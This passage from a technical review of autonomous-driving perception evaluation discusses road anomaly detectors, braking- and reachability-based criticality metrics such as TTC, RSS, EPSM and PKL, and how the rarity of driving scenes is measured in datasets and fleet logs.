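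This method helps most with small obstacles. On Fishyscapes Lost & Found, it raised average precision from 17.20% to 67.41%, and to 75.01% with extra text prompts for unusual objects. It gained 4.68 points on the Obstacle track but lost 1.30 points on the Anomaly track. All these figures come from validation images, and there are only 10 for the Anomaly track and 30 for the Obstacle track.

Geometry may explain part of the pattern. In the image, a box lying on the road is surrounded by road, so it leaves a gap in the road area. A tall object nearby overlaps the buildings or sky behind it, so it leaves a notch in the road's outline instead. The method also relies on the twentieth of the segmentation network's roughly 100 mask predictions, which the researchers found to follow the road. After retraining, a different mask might follow the road, and someone would have to identify it again.

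In *LARAD*, Mu, Chen and Xu (2026) try to teach the detector which objects belong on the road. A traffic cone is harmless at the roadside but a hazard in the lane, although it looks the same in both places. Detectors trained on objects pasted from other datasets may learn only to spot unusual textures. Mu and colleagues therefore cut objects out of the background of Cityscapes scenes, pasted them onto the road, and removed implausible results by hand. This gave them more than 6,000 training images in which objects with familiar textures appear in the wrong place. Adding these images to the training data raised average precision on RoadAnomaly from 92.08% to 94.13%.

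That is a useful gain, but the paper does not separately test familiar objects in the wrong place, so it is unclear how much the detector learned about location. In one of the failures that Mu and colleagues show, it marked distant mountains as anomalous, which a detector that had learned road layout well should not do. It was also weaker on Fishyscapes Lost & Found, where its average precision was 77.81%, against 93.55% for a rival, PixOOD. Mu and colleagues attribute this to their detector's reliance on context, which makes very small, isolated obstacles harder to detect.

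### The best scores in 2026

On SegmentMeIfYouCan, the best detectors now have an average precision above 95% on both tracks. The last two rows below give different figures for the same method.

| Method | Anomaly AP (%) | Anomaly FPR95 (%) | Obstacle AP (%) | Obstacle FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LARAD (July 2026) | 96.59 | 2.51 | 90.61 | 0.07 |
| SAFe (September 2026) | 95.9 | 4.1 | 95.5 | 0.04 |
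| UNO (2024) | 96.3 | 2.0 | 93.2 | 0.2 |
| SOTA, from its own paper | 96.39 | 1.90 | 98.26 | 0.04 |
| SOTA, from the SAFe paper | 93.9 | 7.9 | 91.9 | 0.1 |

The disagreement about SOTA is larger than most of the differences between methods, and the disagreement about PixOOD is even larger. Delić and colleagues measured an average precision of 40.6% for PixOOD on Fishyscapes Lost & Found, less than half the figure that Mu and colleagues list. The papers do not explain these gaps, which may come from different versions of a method or different sets of images. A difference of a point or two between papers is therefore no reason to prefer one detector over another.

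A method can also get a high pixel score while missing objects. The objects on the Anomaly track cover between 0.5% and 40% of the image, so one large animal can count as much as 80 small ones in pixel scores. SegmentMeIfYouCan therefore also has an object-level F1 score, which combines the share of objects found with the share of detections that are correct. By Zheng and colleagues' own figures, SOTA's F1 score is only 61.47 out of 100 on the Anomaly track and 69.64 on the Obstacle track.

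Not all of these detectors are fast enough for a vehicle. SAFe needs 7.7 seconds per image, during which time a car at 50 km/h travels 107 metres. LARAD needs 0.07 seconds, or about one metre of travel, though it was timed on a different graphics card.

### Beside the road

Road filters treat everything off the road as irrelevant. The false alarms on vegetation and buildings that Zheng and colleagues want to remove are harmless, but a filter that sets every off-road score to 0 also removes a deer standing on the verge. Even if the deer's pixels have an anomaly score of 0.9, the filter multiplies it by 0, as it would for a hedge.

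A critical region raises the same problem for a child about to enter the road, although she belongs to a known class and the anomaly detector is not meant to find her. Suppose she is two metres from the road and running towards it at 3 metres per second. She reaches it in about 0.7 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 9 metres. If the network misses her while she is still outside the region, the check does not count the error, even though those frames were the best chance to brake early.

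The critical region that Cheng and colleagues use has another weakness, because a fixed part of the image covers a narrower strip of ground close to the car. For their example camera, assuming an image twice as wide as it is high, as in Cityscapes, the middle 60% of the image extends 6 metres to either side of the camera's axis at a distance of 50 metres, but only 1.2 metres at 10 metres. A child standing still 1.5 metres to the side would drop out of the region once the car was within 12.5 metres, even though she would be only about half a metre from the path of a car two metres wide. The team lets the user choose the region, so an engineer with a depth map could define it in metres on the ground.

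The road region can also be wrong. If the segmentation network labels a stretch of snowy road as terrain, a filter removes every obstacle on it. If the network labels a mattress as road, the mattress leaves no gap in Yan and Elger's outline, so it is never passed to CLIP. In both cases the filter depends on the network whose mistakes it is meant to catch. A map is independent of the network, but it can have errors too. The Waymo car that hit a utility pole in Phoenix was using a map with no hard road edge between the pole and the drivable surface.

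Road filters also fail to remove false alarms on the road. In the lidar data of Zhang and colleagues, most of the older detector's 67.54 million false points were on the road surface, so a road filter would have kept them.

None of the three benchmarks tests the assumption properly. The Obstacle track ignores everything off the road, so it can show which obstacles a filter wrongly removes but not which false alarms it correctly removes. Fishyscapes Lost & Found shows both, but its hazards are on the road. The Anomaly track includes animals beside the road but does not distinguish an animal about to cross from one behind a fence.

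A safer way to reduce false alarms is to suppress what the software recognises as harmless background, instead of everything off the road. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (He, Tang and colleagues, 2026) does this by comparing image features with text descriptions of the known classes. Sky and trees then get lower anomaly scores, while a deer in front of the trees can keep a high one. On the Anomaly track, this lowered the original detector's FPR95 from 14.6% to 3.5%. On the Obstacle track, where false alarms in the sky do not count, FPR95 rose from 0.2% to 0.6%. The researchers set the weights of their three sources of evidence by hand, using several datasets, so the gain may be smaller on new roads.

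SAFe similarly gives the lowest score in the image to everything a second model recognises as road, sidewalk, terrain, vegetation or sky. This raised its average precision on Fishyscapes Lost & Found from 77.2% to 81.3%, but it also raised FPR95 from 6.7% to 11.0%. FPR95 may have risen because the second model labelled some small obstacles as road, so they also got the lowest score.

An engineer could combine this kind of suppression with a strip on each side of the road where unknown objects keep their full score. The strip's width should depend on how quickly a child or a deer could reach the vehicle's path, which a single image does not show.

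## How do distance and motion change the danger of a missed road user?

A child two metres from the road is in far more danger if she is running towards it than walking away. The weighted IoU of Breitenstein and colleagues treats both cases alike because its time-to-collision weight uses the same speed for every pixel. Object detectors, however, output each road user as a separate box with a position in metres and often a speed, so researchers evaluating them can use these values to compute whether the vehicle could still stop.

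### Braking distance and time to collision

A vehicle at speed $v$ that reacts after a delay $t_r$ and then slows down at a constant rate $a$ needs this distance to stop:

$$d = v\,t_r + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

A car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 16 metres to stop if it reacts after 0.3 seconds and brakes hard at 8 m/s². Breitenstein and colleagues calculate 60 metres for the same speed, assuming a slower reaction and gentler braking, so the range in which a miss counts as dangerous depends heavily on the assumed reaction time and braking. In *Criticality Metrics for Relevance Classification in Safety Evaluation of Object Detection*, Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025) consider braking distance suitable for static objects but possibly too short for moving ones, which may come closer while the vehicle brakes.

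Time to collision (TTC), which dates from 1972, takes the other road user's speed into account. It divides the gap $R$ by the closing speed $\Delta v$:

$$\mathrm{TTC} = \frac{R}{\Delta v}$$

For a stationary object, the closing speed is the vehicle's own speed. For oncoming traffic it is the sum of the two speeds, and for a car ahead it is the difference. Researchers usually call an object critical if its time to collision (TTC) is below a threshold, but published thresholds range from 1 to 4 seconds.

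Time to collision (TTC) underestimates the danger when one car closely follows another at the same speed. At 108 km/h with a gap of 5 metres, the closing speed is zero and the TTC is infinite, so the car ahead counts as harmless. If it brakes and the car behind brakes equally hard 0.3 seconds later, the car behind needs a gap of 9 metres to avoid a crash.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of mathematical driving rules from 2017, covers this case with a minimum following distance:

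$$d_s = \left[v_1\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_1\rho^2 + \frac{(v_1+\rho a_1)^2}{2b_1} - \frac{v_2^2}{2b_2}\right]_+$$

Here $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, $\rho$ is the response time, $a_1$ is the rear car's maximum acceleration during that time, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the braking rates. The plus sign means a negative result counts as zero. With no acceleration, equal speeds and equal braking, the formula reduces to $v_1\rho$, which gives the 9 metres.

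### Two pedestrians at the same distance

Suppose a car two metres wide drives at 50 km/h towards two pedestrians. Both are 30 metres ahead and 3 metres to the right of the centre of the car's path, and both walk at 1.4 m/s. One walks towards the lane and the other away from it. The car reaches their position in 2.2 seconds.

| | Walking towards the lane | Walking away |
|---|---|---|
| Distance ahead | 30 m | 30 m |
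| Distance from the centre of the path now | 3 m | 3 m |
| The same distance when the car arrives | 0 m | 6 m |
| TTC at constant speed and direction | 2.2 s | No collision |
| Could be in the path if they turn or speed up | Yes | Yes |

For the pedestrian walking towards the lane, an engineer can also compute how hard the car must brake. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* uses this formula for objects moving at constant speed:

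$$a_{\text{brake}} = \frac{\Delta v^2}{2\,(R - \Delta v\, t_r)}$$

With a delay of 0.3 seconds, the car has to brake at 3.7 m/s² if it detects the road user at once, and at 8.1 m/s² if the network misses her for one second. If the miss lasts longer than about 1.2 seconds, the required braking exceeds 10 m/s², roughly the limit of a car's brakes, and only steering or a change in her own movement can prevent the collision. The car can stop in time after a miss of two frames but not after one of two seconds, though both can look equally bad in a single image.

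The last row of the table follows from reachability, which means working out every place a road user could be within a given time. If the pedestrian walking away can turn round instantly and walk fast, at 2.8 m/s, she can be anywhere within 6 metres of her present position when the car arrives, and the edge of the car's path is only 2 metres away. *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving* (2024) defines TTC as the earliest time at which the reachable areas of vehicle and pedestrian intersect.

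Assuming constant motion gives no weight to the pedestrian walking away, who might still turn round, while assuming the worst case treats both pedestrians alike, even though one is on a collision course. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Pedestrians Using Behavior Modes* (2023) takes a middle way by learning less conservative reachable areas from recorded pedestrians. This seems sensible for ordinary walking, but a child's sudden dash after a ball may be too rare in the recordings to enlarge the area.

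### One score for safety

*A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025) combines such quantities into a single number from 0 to 1. The metric, first presented at a conference in 2020, uses the positions, sizes and speeds of the detected and true objects, the vehicle's own speed, its braking ability in the current weather, and the time the detector needed to find each object.

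The score starts from standard measures of detection and tracking quality. The software then predicts where all road users will be over a period 1.1 times the vehicle's braking time, and marks a missed object as critical if the prediction puts it within the RSS safety distance. The most serious critical miss in a frame multiplies the score by 0.9 if a crash would have almost no effect, 0.75 if it would cause minor injuries, 0.5 if it would cause serious injuries, and 0 if it would probably cause a death.

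In an example from KITTI, a German driving dataset, a detector found five of nine objects with no false alarms, so its precision was 100%. Its safety score was 0 because one of the four objects it missed was a cyclist on a collision course. Volk and colleagues had raised the speeds in this scene to create the collision, so the example doesn't show how often real scenes score 0.

The team also compared three image-based detectors. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average precision from the previous section, computed for detected boxes and averaged over the object classes.

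| | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN | RRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, mAP | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| KITTI, safety score | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| Simulated country road, mAP | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| Simulated country road, safety score | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

On KITTI, Faster R-CNN has a clearly higher mAP than YOLOv3 but a slightly lower safety score. On the country road, RRC has the best safety score although its recall is only 14%. Volk and colleagues attribute the high scores there to the scene having only two objects, one of them too far away to matter. Ignoring the distant car is fair, but a score based on one object is weak evidence about a detector.

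Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, simplify the object part of this metric and add a score for lane detection. Each object gets a criticality $C$ and a severity $I$, both between 0 and 1, and its weight is their product. For vehicles, one component of the criticality is a smooth function of TTC:

$$C_{\mathrm{TTC}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{3(\mathrm{TTC}-2.5)}}$$

This component falls from almost 1 at one second to almost 0 at four seconds, which avoids a hard threshold. Other components cover near misses and vehicles approaching from behind. The final score gives the worst missed object 16 times the normal weight and the next worst 4 times, so that many good detections cannot easily offset one dangerous miss.

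As the paper describes it, pedestrians get a criticality of 1 when they are closer to the vehicle than the distance they walk in four seconds, which is 5.6 metres at 1.4 m/s. The pedestrian 30 metres ahead who is walking into the lane would then get a criticality of 1 only about 0.4 seconds before the car reached her, too late for braking to prevent the crash. A pedestrian standing still would not get a criticality of 1 at any distance. The paper does not specify the criticality of pedestrians who fall outside this rule, so its software may handle them more sensibly than the text suggests.

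Severity for pedestrians comes from a statistical model of real accidents, which estimates the probability of death or serious injury from the vehicle's speed $V$, apparently in km/h, and the pedestrian's age $A$:

$$P_{\text{KSI}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(-2.9893\,+\,0.0013V^2\,+\,0.0286A)}}$$

At 50 km/h, this gives 61% for a six-year-old and 93% for an eighty-year-old. The corresponding EPSM severities are 0.49 and 0.74, so missing the child counts as less severe than missing the older person. Using age to weight detection errors is a value judgement, even if the injury model is accurate. It is also hard to reconcile with the principle, discussed under confusion costs, that a vehicle should treat all humans alike.

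Gamerdinger and colleagues tested EPSM on DeepAccident, a simulated dataset of crashes, using artificial detectors whose errors they could control. In one scene, the detector missed a car approaching from the left. Over 28 frames, the object score fell from 0.74 to 0.04, while F1 stayed between 0.76 and 0.93. Across all 4,995 frames, the mean F1 was 0.974 and the mean object score was 0.697. Because the detectors were artificial, these averages show how the metric behaves and don't measure the safety of any real system.

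A single score makes detectors easy to compare, but the formula that produces it doesn't determine which scores count as good. Volk and colleagues label a score between 0.4 and 0.6 "good", with a low probability of minor injuries. EPSM labels the same range "bad", with the same description of injuries.

### Braking effort instead of a score

The effort-based metrics of March 2026 keep the consequences of different errors apart. They take in the true and detected objects over time, and output three physical quantities:

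- *Maximum Deceleration Rate* is the hardest braking that a missed object would have required at any moment during the miss.
- *False Speed Reduction* is the average braking that a phantom object would cause, multiplied by how long the phantom lasts.
- *Lateral Evasion Acceleration* is the sideways acceleration needed to steer around the object instead.

The researchers applied these metrics to cars and trucks in nuScenes and a second driving dataset, Argoverse 2, but not to pedestrians. On nuScenes cars, total False Speed Reduction was 4,723 m/s for BEVFusion, a detector that uses lidar and cameras, and 60,242 m/s for the lidar-based AB3DMOT. For missed cars the order was reversed, with summed braking peaks of 9,766 m/s² for BEVFusion and 7,550 m/s² for AB3DMOT. A combined score could hide this trade-off. However, the team used the same confidence threshold for detectors with different calibration,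 so adjusting the thresholds may remove part of the difference.

False Speed Reduction is measured in metres per second, but its values can be unrealistic. The largest for a single phantom was 200 m/s, or 720 km/h, faster than any car on the road, because the formula adds up braking as if the car could keep slowing down for the whole 20 seconds. The figure is still useful for ranking persistent phantoms, but it does not predict how much speed a car would lose.

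The metrics also show what happens when a worst-case rule decides which objects to score. The researchers draw an ellipse around each vehicle that grows with time and ask whether two ellipses overlap within five seconds. For a car 1.8 metres wide that may accelerate sideways at 2 m/s², the ellipse extends this far to each side after $\tau$ seconds:

$$\sigma_{\text{lat}}(\tau) = 0.9 + \tau^2 \ \text{metres}$$

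The rule assumes that each car could move almost 26 metres sideways in five seconds, so two cars driving side by side could count as a possible collision at more than 50 metres apart. It counted 98% of the missed objects as possible collisions. About 90% of the missed nuScenes cars with a critical braking value were off the vehicle's path, typically more than 20 metres to the side.

A stricter test, which moves each vehicle's box along one predicted path, kept only 2% of the missed objects. It would also discard the pedestrian walking away from the lane. Neither test accounts for lanes or barriers, and the researchers recommend adding a map. They present the metrics as a way to find candidates for inspection. The 90% figure supports this use, since most of the apparently critical misses need further inspection.

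This weakens one of the paper's arguments against TTC. Of the 3,237 missed objects whose required braking was above 3 m/s², 32% had a TTC above 4 seconds, so a 4-second TTC threshold would have excluded them. Some may be real dangers that constant-speed TTC does not capture, for example because the other car is braking. But many may be cars on another road, and the paper does not separate the two groups.

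### A measure for pedestrians

Pedestrians need different assumptions from cars because they can stop or turn almost at once. Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving*, give each pedestrian a roughly circular reachable area, shifted slightly forwards because turning round takes time. They assume a fast walk of 2.8 m/s. They class a pedestrian as critical if this area overlaps the area the vehicle could reach. They also class anyone on the road ahead within twice the braking distance as critical. The method doesn't grade how severe the danger is.

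The team compared this rule with older ones on 161,744 frames derived from DeepAccident. Precision and recall here measure how well the pedestrians a rule marks as critical match those labelled critical in the dataset. SACRED is a set of worst-case rules designed for motorways.

| Rule | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TTC | 99.3 | 2.9 |
| RSS distances | 61.4 | 28.2 |
| SACRED | 9.0 | 80.2 |
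| New pedestrian rule | 95.9 | 44.9 |

TTC is almost always right when it marks a pedestrian as critical, but it finds only 3% of the pedestrians labelled critical. SACRED finds most of them, but also marks a great many others. The new rule is the best compromise in the table, with a reported F1 of 0.57 against 0.39 for RSS, although the new rule's precision and recall would give about 0.61. It still misses more than half of the pedestrians labelled critical, which is a lot for a rule meant to be cautious.

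The researchers derived these labels from other criticality formulas and from a reachability analysis that also draws a circle around each pedestrian, not from records of who was hurt. Agreement with the labels therefore partly shows that two similar rules produce similar results.

The same concern applies to the paper's most impressive result. A random forest, a model made of many decision trees, was trained to predict the labels for all road users from data such as position, size, speed and visibility, and reached an F1 of 0.936 (0.96 in the abstract). However, the labels were calculated from much of the same data, and the team chose the forest's decision threshold on the test set. The forest may conveniently replace several formulas, but the result does not show that it recognises danger better than they do.

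### Does the planned path change?

Another way to judge a missed object is to ask what a planner would have done differently had it known about the object. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, trained a neural planner on 1.2 million vehicle trajectories from nuScenes. It takes in a map and the objects of the past two seconds, and outputs probabilities for where the vehicle will be at 16 moments over the next four seconds. The team runs it once with the true objects $o^*$ and once with the detected objects $\hat{o}$, and adds up the differences:

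$$\mathrm{PKL} = \sum_{\Delta} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(x_{t+\Delta}\mid o^*)\,\|\,p(x_{t+\Delta}\mid \hat{o})\big)$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they differ. As a simplified example, suppose the planner assigns a probability of 90% to stopping and 10% to driving on when its input includes a pedestrian. If removing her changes these to 20% and 80%, the divergence is 1.15. If removing a parked car changes them only to 88% and 12%, the divergence is 0.002. Removing each object in turn ranks all objects in the scene by importance, without anyone choosing a weight for distance or speed.

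In the experiments, the planner gave more importance to near and fast vehicles. Philion and colleagues also showed people on a crowdsourcing platform pairs of detection errors that PKL and the standard nuScenes score ranked differently. In 79% of 730 responses, people considered the error with the worse PKL more dangerous. This is modest support for PKL, because some comments suggested that participants had misunderstood the task. The responses also measure perceived danger rather than which errors cause crashes.

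A planner can respond to an object for reasons other than danger, or fail to respond to one that matters. Philion and colleagues' planner takes as input three map layers and five layers with the outlines of objects at different times. None gives an object's type, so a pedestrian is just a small outline. PKL also does not account for severity, so a small change of path to avoid a cyclist counts no more than the same change to avoid a bin.

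*The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (2020) points out that PKL's planner is not given the route, so at an intersection it may be unable to determine whether to turn left or right. The paper also reports that one detector's PKL rose from 0.13 when the vehicle was stationary to 1.35 at the lowest driving speeds, although its mAP hardly changed. This supports PKL, since errors usually matter less when the vehicle is stationary.

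*Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) describes a case in which false objects hardly change the planned path but greatly change the planner's costs for that path. PKL then misses an error that might alter the path in a slightly different scene. *Control-Aware Prediction Objectives for Autonomous Driving* (2022) argues that divergences such as PKL assume some randomness in the controller or the data, which is not always present.

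A team that already has a planner can accept this dependence because it needs to know which errors affect its own vehicle. Physical quantities are safer for comparing detectors across companies, or for labelling scenes that will still be used after the current software is replaced. Using them requires assumptions about braking and motion, but anyone can read and change these.

### Removing the objects that supposedly do not matter

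Researchers can test whether the objects that a rule classes as irrelevant really are. *SURE-Val* (Storms, Mori and Peters, 2023) tests a version of the SACRED rules that the team extended to city traffic. The rules are based on the worst plausible movement of every other road user. The team removed all objects that the rules classed as irrelevant and ran a network that predicts how a human driver will continue. If the objects are irrelevant, the predictions should get no worse.

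The network's predictions differ between runs by an average of 0.33 metres, even with identical input, while its average prediction error is 0.96 metres. Storms and colleagues therefore ran it ten times per condition on the nuScenes validation data and compared the full error distributions. They also tested two deliberately bad rules as a control. One removed every object, and the other removed all vehicles within 2 metres of the line straight ahead, which made up only 5% of the objects.

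Both bad rules, used as controls, clearly changed the error distribution. The SACRED-based rules removed 10% of the objects but changed the distribution no more than it varied between two runs with all objects present. This is a better test than most relevance rules get, because the controls show that it can detect at least one kind of bad rule that removes few objects.

However, a rule that keeps 90% of the objects does little to separate important from unimportant ones. Storms and colleagues do not know whether a stricter rule would also pass. They tested one prediction network on one dataset and call for more tests in unusual and dangerous situations.

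The dataset-wide comparison is especially weak for rare scenes. Suppose a rule wrongly removes one child about to run into the road among 10,000 harmless parked cars. The network's prediction for that scene may be badly wrong, but the overall distribution barely changes, just as one missed child barely changes mIoU over 500 images. Storms and colleagues cannot judge that scene alone, because random variation in the network makes single predictions unreliable. They raise the same objection to PKL when the planner gives varying results.

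### What carries over to segmentation

The formulas for braking and reachability apply however a network detects people, but a segmented image lacks most of the numbers they need. To use them, an engineer has to add:

- a separate outline for each person
- a depth map or lidar, and the camera's focal length and mounting position, to convert pixels into positions in metres
- several consecutive frames in which the same person has the same identity, to obtain speed and direction
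- the vehicle's own speed and intended path, and ideally a map with lanes and barriers.

Cityscapes has depth maps and separate outlines for people, so a distance for each missed person is within reach, but a speed is not.

In *From Evaluation to Verification*, Lyssenko, Gladisch and colleagues extended pixel-based evaluation to include distance, using the driving simulator CARLA. They tested a segmentation network on 486 images with 1,196 pedestrians. The simulator labelled pixels by class but did not separate individuals, so the team projected each pedestrian's 3D box into the image and read the distance from a depth map. They excluded images with more than seven pedestrians to reduce overlaps.

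The IoU for single pedestrians fell roughly linearly with distance. Part of this fall is probably harmless, because a one-pixel rim of errors takes up a larger share of a small figure. But the result shows why average IoU is a poor measure of safety, since it mixes people 10 metres away with people 100 metres away. Lyssenko and colleagues also found a detection threshold at which the network missed no pedestrian within a given distance in their test set. Requiring no misses within a given distance is much closer to what a planner needs, although it still ignores motion.

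Sideways motion should be fairly easy to add. The camera in that experiment has a 90-degree field of view and produces images 2,048 pixels wide, so one pixel covers about 3 centimetres at 30 metres. A pedestrian crossing at 1.4 m/s at that distance moves almost 5 pixels in a tenth of a second, after the software subtracts the vehicle's own movement. Speed towards or away from the camera is harder to add. If noise alone makes two depth measurements taken a tenth of a second apart differ by half a metre, the estimated speed is wrong by 5 m/s.

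Segmentation also produces partial misses, which most object-level metrics handle with a simple threshold. In *Improving the Safety of 3D Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022) suggest a more useful requirement: a detection should cover the whole object as seen from the vehicle and never place it farther away than it is. In segmentation, the first condition can be measured as the share of a person's pixels that the network finds. The error that Breitenstein and colleagues simulated by relabelling part of a person as road would violate the second condition. Liao and colleagues leave out relative speed and weight all objects equally, so their requirement needs to be combined with a measure of danger.

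An engineer could also use distance and speed to set the width of the roadside strip in which unknown objects keep their full anomaly score. If the car is 2.2 seconds away, the strip must be about 6.5 metres wide to cover a child running at 3 m/s, and 22 metres wide to cover a deer running at 10 m/s. At many places, a 22-metre strip would include the hedge, the pavement and the front gardens.

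## How is the rarity of a driving scene measured?

Braking distances and reachable areas show how dangerous it is to miss a pedestrian who is already there, but not how often a vehicle meets such a scene. Researchers may call a scene "rare" or "long-tail" because a dataset contains few examples of it, because a vehicle seldom meets it per kilometre driven (low exposure), or because it looks strange to a person or an AI model. A scene can be rare in one of these senses and common in another.

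### Snow in datasets and on the road

Cityscapes contains almost no snow because Cordts and colleagues avoided it, but snow is common in Finland. In *Distribution of Road Conditions and Road Temperatures in Finland as Kilometres Driven*, Itkonen, Mesimäki and Innamaa (2022) estimate that 31% of the kilometres driven in January are on snowy surfaces. Over the whole year, snow, ice, sleet and frost account for 12%. They used data from road sensors on 276 stretches of main road. For smaller roads, they adjusted the figures on the advice of winter maintenance experts, so those estimates are rougher.

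How unusual snow is depends on the experience or data it is compared with. It is ordinary to a Finnish driver but unlike anything in the Cityscapes training data.

Other datasets contain plenty of snow because their creators chose to include it. For the *ACDC* dataset, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) picked 1,000 images each of fog, rain and snow and 1,006 of night from their recordings in Switzerland. They kept only the stretches of recording where the condition was intense.

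| Source | Share with snow |
|---|---|
| Finnish roads in January | 31% of kilometres |
| Finnish roads in July | 0.1% of kilometres |
| Cityscapes | Almost none |
| BDD100K, images labelled for segmentation | About 8% |
| ACDC | 25% |

None of the dataset figures is an estimate of how often cars drive through snow. A condition's share can differ even between two parts of the same dataset. According to Sakaridis and colleagues, night scenes make up 40% of the BDD100K images labelled for object detection but only 3% of those labelled for segmentation.

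The proportions also affect test scores. Researchers still use Cityscapes and ACDC as a pair, as in *ICM* (2026), which adapts networks from clear to bad weather. A 4-point gain in fog alone raises a method's average over ACDC's four conditions by 1 point, as much as the same gain at night would, although cars surely spend far more time driving in the dark than in fog.

### Counting labels

The simplest way to measure rarity is to count how many images contain something. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Adaptation*, do this for about 200,000 scenes from 15 driving datasets. A language model lists the elements of each scene from its written description, and each element $e$ gets a rarity value:

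$$r(e) = \log\frac{N+\alpha}{n_e+\alpha}$$

Here $N$ is the number of images, $n_e$ is the number that contain the element, and $\alpha$ is a small constant that keeps the value finite when $n_e$ is 0. With 200,000 images and natural logarithms, an element found in 20 images gets about 9.2, and one found in half of them gets 0.7. The software adds up the values in an image and multiplies the total by a correction for its number of objects $n_i$, compared with the average $\bar{n}$:

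$$R(i) = \Big(\sum_{e \in i} r(e)\Big)\,\frac{k+1}{k\,(1-b+b\,n_i/\bar{n})+1}$$

The correction stops an image from scoring high just because it shows many common things. With $k = 1.5$ and $b = 0.75$, both within the range the team allows, it multiplies the total by 0.69 for an image with twice the average number of objects.

Adding the logarithms treats the elements as independent. A snowplough in snow therefore counts as two rare elements, although snowploughs and snow tend to occur together. A child and a parked car are both common, so a child stepping out from behind a parked car gets a low rarity score.

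The counts also come from a collection that already favours unusual scenes. Several of the merged datasets consist of corner cases, and Mao and colleagues added a Waymo dataset of unusual scenes because the others had too few. The rarest terms they list include geese, a ship and a police officer. Police officers are common in most cities, so this count may partly reflect what happened to be included in the descriptions. The team took the highest-scoring 1.25% of images, about 2,500, and people then chose the 1,000 most challenging and uncommon, so the selection depended on difficulty as well as rarity.

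*TaCarla* (2026) uses a similar formula for a dataset from the CARLA simulator, averaging over the words of each scene's description. It then rescales the scores so that the most ordinary description gets 0 and the rarest gets 1. As with Bolte and colleagues' detector, some scene always scores 1, so scores from two datasets are not comparable. Because the scenes are simulated, the underlying counts also depend on what the designers chose to include. For example, TaCarla contains 43 blocked intersections, while Bench2Drive, another CARLA dataset, contains 582.

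Counting also requires correct tags. AI models can be fairly good at tagging. In *X-Blocks* (2026), a model that sorted written explanations of driving by context agreed with one human annotator in 90% of cases and with another in 80%. But even a small error rate can greatly distort the count of a rare category. If a hazard appears in one clip in 10,000 and the software wrongly tags one clip in 1,000 as containing it, the count is about eleven times the true number.

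### Rare compared with what?

*Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026) describes KITScenes LongTail, a dataset of 1,000 nine-second scenarios recorded around Karlsruhe, Heidelberg, Mannheim and the Black Forest. The researchers planned routes past many construction zones and searched the recordings for bad weather, road closures and accidents. They took their idea of rarity partly from another dataset.

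One method for finding further types of long-tail scene uses nuScenes as a reference. It ranks the dataset's categories from most to least common and adds up their shares until they reach 80%. The remaining categories count as long-tail. Daytime alone makes up about 88% of nuScenes, so night is long-tail. Driving straight and regular turns make up about 90% of the manoeuvres, so overtaking and lane changes are long-tail too.

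A different reference dataset would give a different result. Scenes other than night make up only 60% of the BDD100K detection images, so the same rule would class night as common there. Wagner and colleagues also include overtaking at more than 100 km/h, which is routine on German motorways, partly because nuScenes has no speeds above about 60 km/h.

This matters little for the dataset's main purpose, which is to test whether AI planners act on their stated reasoning in situations that require it. But "long-tail" here often means "uncommon in nuScenes", and the proportions do not describe traffic in south-west Germany. The team also made an exception for ordinary driving at intersections, which it included to test whether planners follow instructions.

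### Mining a fleet's logs

A company with a fleet can get closer to measuring exposure, because its logs also include uneventful driving. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes Waymo's dataset for end-to-end driving, which comes from such logs. The dataset contains 4,021 segments of 20 seconds each, which would add up to about 22 hours, but the paper gives the total as about 12.

Waymo's software searched the logs with AI models and rules that use automatic labels for objects, tracks and maps. The search covered 11 categories, including construction, pedestrians, cyclists, vehicles cutting in, and debris or animals on the road. People then reviewed the results and discarded scenes they did not consider long-tail.

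Xu and colleagues tried this on 6,391,012 miles of recent driving. The software selected 6,888 miles, or 0.1%, and human reviewers kept about 30% of that. The paper therefore gives the frequency of its scenes as less than 0.03%, though 30% of 6,888 miles is about 0.032% of the total.

This figure is a share of miles for all categories together, so it does not give the frequency of any one kind of scene. Even a small share of miles can mean regular encounters. If each scene lasts 20 seconds at 30 mph, it covers a sixth of a mile, and a vehicle would meet a scene of any kind roughly every 500 miles. A fleet that drives millions of miles would meet thousands of them.

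The true share of such scenes could be higher. Reviewers removed wrong selections, but the paper does not describe a search for long-tail scenes in the 99.9% of miles the software did not select. If the automatic labels missed a pedestrian, for example, a rule about pedestrians would not flag the scene. The result also depends on where and when Waymo drives, and the paper does not name the cities.

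Many of the rules select for danger as well as rarity. They cover pedestrians crossing with low visibility, cyclists losing control nearby, aggressive cut-ins, and debris that could damage the vehicle. Something unusual but harmless beside the road would match few of them.

### Asking an AI model to grade clips

To compare the rarity of scenes in their Waymo dataset with those in other datasets, Xu and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model that can process images and text, to grade the test scenes of each. They gave the model front-camera images and a prompt describing four tiers of rarity, and it returned a score from 0 to 100, a list of rare factors and an explanation. The researchers then ranked each dataset's scenes by score and calculated the average for the top 10%, the top 20% and so on. The top 10% of the Waymo dataset averaged about 93, and its average was higher than those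 of the other datasets at every cutoff.

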